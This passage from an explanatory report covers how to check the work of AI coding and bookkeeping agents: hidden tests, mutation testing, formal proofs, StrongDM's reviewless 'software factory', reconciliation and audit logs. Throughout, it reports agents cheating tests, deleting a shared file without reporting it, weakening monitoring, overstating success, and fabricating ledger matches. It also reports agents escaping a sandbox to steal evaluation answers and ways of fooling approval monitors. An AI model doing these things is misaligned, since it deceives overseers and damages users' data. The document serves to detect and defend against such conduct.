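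Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports cheating rates averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate among the 20 models was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

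Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling tests. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The figures therefore don't measure how often agents pass tests fraudulently.

Gemini 3.8 Flash also ended 97.3% of its FEATUREARC stages with its own tests passing, but only 49.6% of those stages passed the hidden tests. An honest misreading of the task produces the same pattern, so this gap isn't evidence of cheating.

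Some agents have gone much further to pass a check. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Serious misconduct seems to be much rarer in everyday coding. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined transcripts from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions. In 1.9% of them, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. In 1.8%, it seriously overstated its success, for example by declaring an incomplete task done. The true rates may be higher, since a transcript may not show that a confident claim was false.

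Users report few cases of test tampering. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. But users can report only what they notice, and tampering with a test hides the failure that would have alerted them.

### Hidden tests

Hiding some tests from the agent makes several of these shortcuts harder, because the agent can't edit those tests or copy the expected answers from them. If someone else writes the hidden tests from the original requirements, the tests can also expose a misreading of those requirements. For this reason, the small team that never looks at its code keeps its test scenarios where its agents can't access them.

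Hidden tests become less useful if a team sends every failure back to the agent, because the agent can gradually fit its code to those particular tests. The team therefore has to keep some in reserve.

The benchmarks also had finished code to check their hidden tests against, which most companies lack. Wang and colleagues took their hidden tests from projects in which human developers had already built the feature, and confirmed that the developers' code passed them. A company that asks an agent for something new has no such code, so someone must first decide what the right answers are. In the shipping example, a hidden test for a $50 order helps only if its author read the rule correctly.

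### Testing the tests

*Mutation testing*, which the computer scientist Richard Lipton proposed in 1971, measures how much a set of tests would notice. A tool makes a small change to the program, called a mutant, and runs the tests again. If they still pass, they can't tell the altered program from the original. These are four mutants of the shipping function, with the original tests for $80 and $20:

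| Change | $80 test | $20 test | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| `>` becomes `>=` | Passes | Passes | No |
| `50` becomes `51` | Passes | Passes | No |

The tests run every line but detect only half of the mutants. Both undetected mutants affect orders close to $50, where the bug is. If the developer adds tests for orders of $50 and $51 and takes the expected results from the shop's rule, the $50 test will fail and expose the bug.

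If the developer also reads the rule as "more than $50", the new tests will expect a $5 shipping charge on the $50 order and free shipping on the $51 order. All four mutants will then fail at least one test, giving the tests a perfect score, and the shop will keep charging for shipping on orders of exactly $50. Mutation testing shows where tests are missing, but it doesn't supply the expected answers.

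The method can also be slow. Running a five-minute test suite on a thousand mutants, one after another, would take more than three days, although tools save time by running only the tests that reach the altered line. Some mutants don't change the program's behaviour, so no test could detect them, and a developer may waste time trying to write one.

### Rules tested on generated inputs

A *property-based test* checks code against a general rule instead of individual expected answers, using a tool that generates hundreds of inputs. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the best-known early tool, QuickCheck, in 2000.

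Suppose an agent writes a function that divides a bill into equal monthly instalments and rounds each one to the nearest cent. An ordinary test divides $90 into three instalments of $30 and passes. A property-based test generates many bills and checks that the instalments for each add up to the total. It soon tries something like $100 in three instalments. The function returns $33.33 three times, which comes to $99.99, and the test fails.

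The rule is an invariant, like the ones SilentGuard used to check agents' data. It serves as the oracle, so nobody had to work out the correct instalments for that bill. It would also catch an agent that had memorized the answer for $90.

But a function that charged the whole $100 in the first month and nothing afterwards would also pass, because its instalments add up to the bill. To exclude it, somebody must add a second rule, for example that no two instalments may differ by more than one cent. An agent can write such rules itself, but if it has misunderstood what the customer wants, its rules will probably contain the same mistake.

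### Proofs that cover every input

Generated tests try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ different 16-byte inputs, far more than any computer could test. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input. A program called a proof checker confirms each step, so it hardly matters whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

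The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds generated inputs to open-source programs to make them crash. Claude took the small test programs that OSS-Fuzz uses for this and proved that no input within a size limit would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such programs and inputs under 64 MB. They don't cover parts of a library that these programs never reach.

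The proofs also apply to a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor, but most servers use x86 processors. Soon afterwards, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like Anthropic's proofs, it covers the compiled program that the processor runs, so a bug in the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, can't introduce errors after the proof.

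All of this is strong protection against crashes and memory errors, which cause many security flaws, but it doesn't catch the shipping bug. The shipping function never crashes, so a proof that it is free of crashes would succeed even though customers with $50 orders still paid $5.

To prove that the code follows the shipping rule, someone has to state the rule as a theorem. If they write that every order of $50 or more ships free, the attempt to prove it will fail at exactly $50 and expose the bug. If they write "more than $50" instead, the proof checker will accept the proof despite the bug.

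Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about proofs written entirely by AI. They cite Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic and had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software packages into a formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells formal verification, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because a proof verifies only its own model and specification. They say that choosing what to prove becomes the hard part as proofs get easier to produce.

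For the shipping function, that specification is one sentence, and the shop's manager could check it without reading any code. A billing system's specification might have hundreds of rules, and a manager could miss an error in them as easily as a reviewer could miss one in code.

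## A software team that stopped reading its code

In July 2025, the security company StrongDM set up a three-person team whose rules barred people from writing or reviewing the code. StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, so a hidden mistake could let the wrong person in. This was the small team Willison had met when he described the "dark software factory".

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and technology chief, led the team and published its method in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* in February 2026. McCarthy (2026) writes that the team didn't get far until it added tests, and that the agents then began to take shortcuts, such as returning "true" to pass a narrow test. The agents could also rewrite any test stored with the code.

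### What replaced the reviewer

The team tests its software with *scenarios*, end-to-end stories about what a user does and should get. It often stores them outside the codebase, and a language model judges the result of each run. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, traces the idea to the software tester Cem Kaner's work in 2003 and compares it to hiring an outside testing team.

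Much of StrongDM's new software contains AI agents itself, so the same request can turn out differently each time. The team therefore replaced a single pass or fail with a score:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed

To get enough runs, the team built simulated copies of six services that its software works with: Okta (which manages logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these "digital twins" without hitting the real services' usage limits. It can also simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services, then replay them under identical conditions.

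Willison reports that coding agents built the twins, mostly from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created them, aimed for full compatibility with the popular libraries that programs use to connect to each service. The team then compares each twin with the live service until it finds no more differences, according to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*.

### One scenario from specification to verdict

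Suppose StrongDM wants managers to be able to give a contractor temporary access to a Google Drive folder. The details below are invented, but the steps follow the published method:

1. A person specifies that a manager can grant access for up to 30 days and that it must end on time. A separate scenario, which the coding agents can't see, has a manager share a folder for a week. On the eighth day, the contractor must be unable to open it.
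2. The coding agents write the program from the specification.
3. The system starts the simulated Okta, Slack and Drive. AI agents play the manager and the contractor, with the clock sped up.
4. The system runs the scenario 200 times and records what happens.
5. A language model reads each record and decides that 190 of the runs would satisfy the manager, a score of 95%.
6. A sample of the results goes back to the coding agents. They find that in the other 10 runs the contractor had saved a sharing link that still worked, and they fix the program.

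The cycle repeats until the hidden scenarios "pass (and stay passing)", as StrongDM's *The Principles* puts it. McCarthy compares the scenarios to a holdout set, the data that AI developers keep out of training to test a model fairly. The comparison is loose because the agents see some of the results.

The score can also hide a serious failure. If 50 scenarios run 20 times each and 980 of the 1,000 runs are satisfactory, satisfaction is 98%. The 20 failures might be spread across many scenarios, or a single scenario, such as one in which a dismissed employee should lose access, might have failed all 20 times. The team would have to look at each scenario separately to tell which.

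### Which errors the factory would notice

StrongDM's account gives no detection times. The entries in this table follow from how the system works:

| Error | What would signal it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function that a correct scenario covers | A lower score | Minutes to hours |
| Wrong function because someone misread the need | A user's complaint | After release, if at all |
| Security hole | A scenario that tries the right attack | Hours with such a scenario, perhaps years without one |
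| Slow data corruption | A long scenario that also checks stored data | Hours with such a scenario, perhaps months without one |
| Code that becomes hard to change | Rising time and cost per change | Weeks to months |

The factory is most useful for finding rare faults that occur in ordinary use. If a fault affects one request in 5,000, customers who make 100 requests a day would run into it about every 50 days. At 2,000 runs an hour, the factory would run into it about every two and a half hours. But the fault would lower the score by only 0.02 percentage points, so someone has to investigate individual failures as well as watch the average.

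Security holes are harder to catch because they may cause no trouble until somebody attacks. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Software factories and the agentic moment* argued that testers won't look for a flaw such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a text field, unless someone who understands the code guides them. This seems too strong, since an AI tester can try well-known attacks on any text field, and StrongDM lists "adversarial use" among the things it feeds into its loop. But a person or scanner reading the code would have a better chance than a tester of finding a hole that opens only under some unusual internal condition.

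StrongDM's *Techniques* describes judging code only by its externally observable behaviour, which can miss corrupted data. Suppose the folder program cuts off the contractor on time but leaves the permission marked "active" in its database. The contractor can't open the folder, so every run looks satisfactory. Eight months later, an administrator rebuilds the permissions from that database after an outage, and hundreds of former contractors get their access back. A scenario that starts with an empty database and ends after one contractor would not reveal the error.

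No scenario measures whether code is getting harder to change. Another Hacker News commenter pointed out that agents need more time and computing to work in messy code, so the problem might still show up indirectly in the factory's AI bill. But McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, and a team that treats high spending as a sign of progress could easily fail to see a rising bill as a warning.

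The tests also depend on how closely the twins match the real services. If the real Drive takes ten minutes to withdraw access and the simulated one does it instantly, the program can pass every scenario and still leave a folder open. StrongDM's comparisons with the live services should catch many such differences, but the services keep changing, so the comparisons have to continue for as long as the product exists. One former StrongDM customer on Hacker News predicted "constant breakage" because of these changes. A developer building similar twins asked how the team detects when a service no longer matches its twin, which seems a more useful way to put the objection.

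### Better models or better checks

McCarthy's case for the factory starts with an improvement in AI models. Before late 2024, he writes, agents that kept working on a program accumulated errors until it collapsed. With a version of Claude 3.5 released that October, long runs began to "compound correctness" instead. Conffab's *StrongDM Software Factory* (2026) reproduces the team's graph of the idea, with one line labelled 1.01 and the other 0.99. If each step multiplied quality by those numbers, 100 steps would give:

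1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The numbers are apparently illustrations, not measurements, but they show why a small change in reliability could matter so much over a long run. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 were far stronger than Claude 3.5, yet they still built on their own unnoticed errors when nobody gave them the results of the hidden tests. StrongDM's agents do get results back, and if correctness compounds in the factory, that feedback is probably much of the reason.

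Phoenix would give the automatic checks nearly all the credit. In a codebase where these checks are strict, Phoenix can leave agents working overnight, which is level 4 on Shapiro's scale. In a client's old codebase with unreliable tests, Phoenix drops back to level 2 in the same week and with the same model. This is one developer's experience, and the older codebase may also be harder for other reasons. Still, the difference is hard to explain by the model's intelligence.

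The model must matter too, because good checks can keep rejecting a weak model's bad work without ever getting good work from it. McCarthy's team began only after the models improved, and Willison reports that agents became much more reliable again in November 2025.

Phoenix's level 5 requires checks so complete that a human reviewer would find nothing more. Almost nobody has reached that point, and Phoenix calls it an "asymptote", something to approach without arriving. A company could test how close it is by having people review a random sample of its agents' changes and count the errors the checks missed. StrongDM reports no such test in its account, and the team adopted its rule against review on its first day.

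### Who decides what is right

Willison found the ban on human review the most interesting of the team's rules, and security software was the last place he would have expected it. He asked how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests, and called this perhaps the most consequential question in software development.

Hiding the scenarios solves part of the problem, but who writes them matters just as much. StrongDM says people define the intent, but McCarthy's account also includes a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, so AI apparently generates at least some of them. The program and its scenarios could then share a misreading, as with the shipping function and its tests. A person curating the scenarios could catch the mistake if they read them more carefully than people read permission prompts.

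One critic on Hacker News called the arrangement "sleight of hand", arguing that the specification and scenarios are now the code and people still maintain them. That is largely true, but it's a weak objection, since a short specification is easier to check than a program. The problem is that the scenarios cover only the situations somebody thought to describe, while the program also does something in all the others.

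Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects on legal grounds that the method inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does. When a reviewed change causes harm, investigators can usually find out who approved it and what that person saw. With this method, there may be no person who saw the faulty code.

### What is known of the results

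No one appears to have independently measured the factory's defects and incidents, or how long they take to detect. StrongDM's own account has no figures for these either, and Hacker News commenters complained about the omission as soon as the account was published.

Outsiders have had little to examine. The team released CXDB, a program of about 32,000 lines that stores agents' conversations and results. A commenter who looked at it in February found that the team had merged its commit history, which removes the dates researchers would need to work out how long defects lasted. For Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory, the team published a detailed specification but no code. Visitors to the factory's website, which the agents apparently also built, found small faults. For example, pressing the right arrow key while viewing an enlarged picture opened a different page.

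In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, Willison explained that the factory method belonged to StrongDM's AI lab and that the company did not yet build its core product this way. The core product's record therefore can't be used to judge the factory.

At the target of $1,000 a day, each engineer would use about $20,000 of AI a month, or $60,000 for the team of three. Willison wrote that the method would be far less interesting to him at that price, although he had experimented with similar ideas on a $200 monthly plan.

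Soon afterwards, on 5 March 2026, the security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, presented a joint product for software factories with "human-gated deployment". A person has to use a key to approve new software before agents can put it into service. The product also uses StrongDM ID, an identity system that the factory team had built.

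The key proves who approved a release, which partly settles who is responsible. It does little to reveal errors, because that person can approve a release without reading anything. McCarthy has since left to run Diffusion, a company that builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to a conference profile on Sched. Diffusion promises its clients "clear ownership" and "risk controls" but gives no results on its website.

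### A two-person factory that kept some human checks

Mechanical Orchard, which modernises old business software, has also adopted StrongDM's two rules. The company argues in *The Software Dark Factory* that following them is safe if a team knows what it wants and how to prove that it got it. Old software is a favourable case because the team can check the replacement's behaviour against the existing program's.

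The most detailed figures come from a smaller team. Cate (2026), in *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory*, reports that the team merged 31 changes in April 2026 and 931 in November. Over the same period, it counted its hotfixes, the urgent changes it made to the live product:

| Month | Hotfixes | Of which repaired defects |
|---|---|---|
| July | 1 | Not stated |
| August | 8 | 7 |
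| September | 1 | Not stated |
| October | 4 | 2 |
| November | 4 | 1 |

The August peak came when the new platform launched and real users found bugs that the checks had missed. After each failure, the team looked for the class of bug behind it and added a check for that whole class. The team now has dozens of these checks, most with a test to prove that the check fails when the bug is present.

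Every bug fix must also come with evidence that its test works. The agent undoes the fix, shows that a named test now fails, and restores the fix. A second system repeats these steps before merging the change. This is a small version of mutation testing. The team spends more on all this checking than on its AI.

Unlike StrongDM, the team lists several points where a person must look:

- An owner approves changes to the database.
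- Before a release, someone accepts or rejects every visible change to the product's pages.
- When a release will alter stored data, someone checks how many rows each step would touch.
- After the release, someone signs in and clicks through the product.

The row counts are an easy way to guard against data corruption. If an agent's change should affect 12 customers but the count is 40,000, a person can see the problem before any data changes, without reading the code.

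Having only one defect hotfix in a month with 931 merged changes is impressive, but it doesn't measure the defect rate, because hotfixes cover only errors that someone noticed and considered urgent. The team may have fixed others in its ordinary changes. Errors introduced in late November had also had only days to surface when Cate published the figures on 1 December.

Cate (2026) explains in *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* that the team's employer, the hiring marketplace Twill, had outgrown its old system and needed a new one with a proper database. The team could therefore build the product and its checks together, an advantage that many companies lack. Cate considers it much harder to add such checks to existing software, which fits Phoenix's experience with the client's old codebase.

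## Bookkeeping agents, reconciliation and audit trails

Cate's team had to build its checks one class of bug at a time, but accountants already have theirs. One is double-entry bookkeeping, which Italian merchants used by the 14th century and the mathematician Luca Pacioli described in print in 1494. Such checks can expose an error that looks normal, even when nobody knows the right figure in advance.

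### Three errors in one month's books

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into at least two accounts, as a debit in one and a credit in another. When a company pays $1,500 in rent, for example, it debits its rent account and credits its cash account by the same amount. Total debits must therefore equal total credits, an invariant that a program can test instantly.

In a bank reconciliation, the bookkeeper compares the company's cash account with the bank's statement, matches the payments and deposits one by one, and explains whatever is left over. Some differences come from timing rather than error, such as when a cheque written on 31 March does not clear until 2 April.

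The monthly close sets a deadline for both checks, because accountants finish the reconciliations and make corrections before they close the month. LedgerLoom's bookkeeping tutorial *Closing + post-close trial balance* explains that closing resets the revenue and expense accounts to zero and moves the month's profit or loss into retained earnings.

Suppose an agent keeps the books of a small design firm that starts March with $10,000 in the bank. It makes three errors:

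| Date | What happened | Agent's debit | Agent's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A customer paid $4,000 | Cash $4,000 | Sales $4,000 |
| 10 March | The firm paid $1,500 in rent | Rent $1,500 | Cash $1,050 |
| 17 March | The firm paid $600 for insurance | – | – |
| 24 March | The firm paid $800 for client meals | Advertising $800 | Cash $800 |

The rent entry breaks the invariant. Debits come to $6,300 and credits to $5,850, a difference of $450. Accounting software normally refuses to save an unbalanced entry, so the agent would find out at once. The amount also helps locate the error, because a difference divisible by 9 often means that two digits were swapped. Here the agent entered 1,050 instead of 1,500.

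Once the agent corrects the rent, debits equal credits even though the insurance payment is still missing, because the agent left out both the debit and the credit for that payment. But the cash account now shows $11,700, while the bank statement shows $11,100. Comparing the two line by line reveals a $600 payment to the insurer that was never entered in the books.

The client meals pass both checks because debits equal credits and $800 did leave the bank. But US tax rules generally let a company deduct the full cost of advertising and only half the cost of client meals, so the firm will deduct $400 too much. To catch this error, someone has to compare the entry with the restaurant's bill. Closing the month makes that less likely, because the advertising account starts again from zero in April.

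If the firm finishes its close five days after a 30-day month ends, an error like the missing payment will go undetected for about 20 days on average. Importing and matching bank transactions every day would cut that to about one day. It would not reveal that the meals were in the wrong account, where they could stay until a tax audit years later.

Reconciliation also depends on the two records being independent. If the agent copies the bank statement into the ledger, the two will agree even about a payment that the firm should never have made. AI monitors that approve payments have a similar weakness. Luca Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that every reliable way of fooling such monitors used a source of evidence that the monitors shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments,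 while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% for the same level of safety.

### A year of a real company's accounts

In July 2025, Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, which tested whether AI agents could keep a company's books month after month. The test used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*. Penrose compared the agents' balances with those of a certified public accountant.

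The best models were more than 95% accurate at first. Public Accountant quotes Penrose as finding that their balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month's close. Accuracy then fell as errors accumulated, because each month's accounts start from the previous month's closing balances.

Some agents also used unrelated transactions to make balances match. The design firm's ledger, for example, shows $600 too much cash. An agent could remove the difference by entering a $600 printing bill that the firm had already paid and recorded in February. The reconciliation would then pass, even though the insurance payment would still be missing and the printing bill would be in the books twice.

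This is reward hacking, like making a function return whatever the test expects. A firm can block this particular trick by requiring every cash entry to name the bank statement line it matches, and by letting each line be used only once. The printing bill's line would already be taken. A program, rather than the agent, should enforce the rule.

AccountingBench covered one company, and its models are now well over a year old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer models still have trouble with month-end work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the marking criteria on average. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on every attempt. For 58% of the tasks, no model got a fully correct answer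 in any attempt.

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose companies whose tasks three earlier models had done badly on. The benchmark also covers each company at only one month-end, so it doesn't measure how errors carry over into later months, which was the most worrying part of Penrose's results.

Benchek and colleagues describe an attempt in which Muse Spark 1.1 made the same kind of mistake as with the client meals, but with more money. The model had to check how a law firm had recorded costs it had paid for clients. Some of these costs belong in an asset account because the firm expects to recover them. That account's balance was $0.00 in both the detailed ledger and the main accounts, and three other comparisons also matched. The model corrected the labels on $2,950 of transactions and concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment, pending a review of records for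 two other cases.

Lawyers' fees of $23,500 were in an expense account when they should have been in the asset account. The document that authorised the firm to recover the fees was in the files, but the model never opened it. The model took the asset account's zero balance as evidence that nothing was wrong, but the error had caused that balance.

As agents improve, more of their remaining errors seem to be of this kind. In *MBABench-2.0*, misreading and poor professional judgement caused 85% of the failed attempts by 12 Claude and GPT agents, while errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For eight weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. Some agents paid employees their full monthly salary twice a month. Double entry can't catch this, because the debits and credits for the inflated payroll still match.

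Scores on simpler accounting tasks have risen quickly. In an early edition of DualEntry's benchmark, the best model scored 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In the company's later results, published in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), no model reached 85%, but the benchmark's current leader has 91.1%. These overall scores combine tasks on which accuracy differs widely. ERP News reported that models were over 90% accurate at classifying transactions and writing journal entries but did much worse on the month-end close.

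Classification needs its own checks because double entry and bank reconciliation don't catch a transaction put in the wrong category. Digits, another accounting software vendor, says the best models match people at this task, with 81% accuracy, or 87% with extra tools. At 87% accuracy, a company with 500 transactions a month would still have 65 in the wrong category, though accountants might disagree about some of them.

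### Telling the agent what doesn't match

When a check fails, the result can also help the agent repair its work. Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, gave six models sets of business documents such as invoices, contracts and bank statements. From each set, a model had to write the journal entries and a balance sheet, which summarises what a company owns and owes. The researchers checked the balance sheet that the model reported, and also used a program to calculate one from the model's own entries:

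| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet calculated from entries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

Four of the models often recorded the transactions well enough and then added them up wrongly. The researchers tried two remedies on 45 sets of documents where Gemini 3 Flash had done this. In the first, the model wrote three drafts and a program used the ledger to choose the best one. This fixed 13 of the 45 balance sheets, or 28.9%. In the second, a program showed the model where its balance sheet disagreed with its entries and let it revise once. This fixed 38, or 84.4%.

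The message listed the disagreements by section. In the researchers' example, the model had reported current assets of $48,500, but its entries added up to $51,300, a difference of $2,800.

A new draft repeats the whole calculation, with a new chance of going wrong at every step. If every draft had the same independent chance of being right, a 28.9% success rate with three drafts would imply a chance of about 11% each:

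chance that at least one of three drafts is right = 1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.29

At that rate, the model would need about 17 drafts to match one revision with feedback, and probably more in practice.

A specific discrepancy narrows the search. If a balance is $2,800 short, the agent can look for a missing $2,800 entry, or for a $1,400 entry on the wrong side, which shifts the balance by twice its amount. The discrepancy also makes the error explicit, so the agent is more likely to notice it. In tests by Obada Kraishan (2026), cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values.

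However, the 45 cases were unusually favourable to feedback. The model's entries were already right, so the totals calculated from them were correct. The message included those totals for every section that disagreed, so the model could copy them. A program that calculated the balance sheet from the entries would have got all 45 right without revision. *AccountAgent* (2026) describes an accounting system that works this way, in which the model reads and interprets documents and conventional software does the arithmetic.

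Feedback is more useful when a program can find a difference but can't resolve it. In the design firm's books, software can report that the $600 bank payment on 17 March has no matching entry. A person or an agent still has to find the insurer's invoice and decide how to record the payment.

Feedback about totals can also make models worse at flagging contradictions. Tumpati and colleagues included document sets with deliberate contradictions, such as an invoice that omitted sales tax on the basis of an expired exemption certificate. The right response was to flag the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. After ledger feedback, the share of contradictions identified correctly fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. The test had only 23 such sets, so these falls amount to about 3, 4 and 12 sets, and the fall for Gemini was not statistically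 significant. Still, a company would be wise to check for contradictions separately before asking an agent to make the totals agree.

### What to log when an agent changes a record

Suppose the design firm discovers the misplaced meals in May. To correct them and look for similar errors, it needs an audit trail, a record of who or what changed which data, when and on what grounds. A useful log entry for the agent's change might look like this:

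| What to log | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Record and time | Journal entry 318, 24 March, 14:07 | Finds every change to the same record |
| Value before | No entry | Allows the firm to reverse the change |
| Value after | Advertising $800, Cash −$800 | Shows exactly what the agent did |
| Source | Restaurant bill 92, bank line 41 | Lets someone check the entry |
| Instruction | "Enter this week's card payments" | Separates a bad request from a bad response |
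| Model and software versions | Version in use since 20 March | Finds other work by the same version |
| Approval | None required under $1,000 | Identifies who, if anyone, reviewed it |

If the new model version turns out to misread restaurant bills, the firm can list every restaurant bill that version has entered since 20 March. Without a record of the version and source, someone would have to check all the expenses again.

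The log should come from the database rather than from the agent's description of its work. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that had to check when three employees' contracts expired and file an alert listing those that ended before a certain date. The agent found all three dates and gave a fluent, confident answer, but the alert it saved was wrong. The benchmark caught the error because it checks the database as well as the answer.

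Every record also needs a permanent identifier. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) asked models to apply a simple operation to every item in a long list. As the combined length of the input and output grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, average accuracy fell by 62.8%. At the longest length, removing the item numbers cut accuracy by about two-thirds on two of the tasks.

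Some of that loss came from the scoring, which matched unnumbered items by position, so one omission could cause every later item to be marked wrong. A ledger import that relies on row order has the same weakness. The models also worked with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so an agent that wrote a script for the job might do much better. Willette and colleagues recommend numbering the items and saving the output in numbered chunks.

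An audit trail should be append-only, meaning software can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its code will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. Someone able to rewrite the whole log could recalculate every code, so the firm should keep a copy of the latest code where the agent can't reach it.

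Accountants treat the ledger itself much the same way. They leave a wrong entry in place and add a *compensating entry* that offsets it. To correct the meals, the firm debits client meals by $800, credits advertising by $800 and refers to the original entry. If March is already closed, the correction may go into May's accounts. March's advertising costs then stay $800 too high and May's are $800 too low, but the total for the year is right.

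Accountants also separate the person who records a transaction from the one who approves it. *AccountAgent* applies this to AI by preventing any one role from both entering and approving a transaction, and it logs every action with its actor and time. These controls protect well against an agent that exceeds its authority, but less well against misunderstandings if both roles use the same model.

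### What the law requires

Several countries' accounting rules already require much of this, whether a person or an agent makes the change. Since April 2023, Indian companies that use accounting software have had to use software that logs and dates every change, with a log that nobody can turn off. Their auditors must report on whether the log was working throughout the year. German tax law forbids changing an accounting record in a way that makes its original content impossible to establish. US securities brokers must keep certain electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion.

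These rules mostly cover what changed, when, and who changed it. They don't specifically require a record of an agent's instructions or model version, which a firm would need to find related errors.

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically, and their providers and users generally have to keep those logs for at least six months. Ordinary bookkeeping isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Even if it were, six months would be too short for many accounting errors, because a tax audit may not reach the client meals for two or three years. A company should keep its logs for at least as long as its errors are likely to stay hidden.

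### Finding the step that went wrong

A complete log doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the cause of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports results from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, in which people had labelled the decisive mistake. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

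That result dates from 2025, but newer ones are not much better. In LongRCA, a 2026 benchmark, the original error typically comes 48 steps before the end, and the best method found the exact step 13.2% of the time. On TRAVERSE, also from 2026, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs.

One difficulty is that errors tend to start early. Researchers had Claude analyse 95 failed runs from Who&When and a second collection, and it typically placed the original error 18% of the way through a run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, this was earlier than the step that people had labelled. Often the plan already contained a wrong assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. People haven't yet checked Claude's analysis, so these figures are provisional.

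The software around the agents can also cause failures. In 25 of the Who&When runs, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those runs, the labels named a different agent as the cause. This kind of failure would be very hard to find in a log that covers only the agents' actions.

Tracing an error in a ledger may be easier, because the firm can start from a wrong record and look up the change that created it. But that change may not be the original mistake. Suppose an agent reads an outdated tax table at step 3 and uses the rate in 40 invoices between steps 20 and 60. The firm can quickly find the steps that wrote the invoices in the log, but it can trace the error back to step 3 only if each invoice also records where its tax rate came from. That link also lets the firm find the other 39 invoices.

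In 72% of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A second reviewer, human or AI, might therefore catch more errors by looking for such contradictions than by reading the agent's conclusions. However, current models may not be able to complete a full audit alone. *AuditBench* tested models on financial statements and found that they struggled to explain the errors they detected and to correct the statements.

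### Checking and undoing actions afterwards

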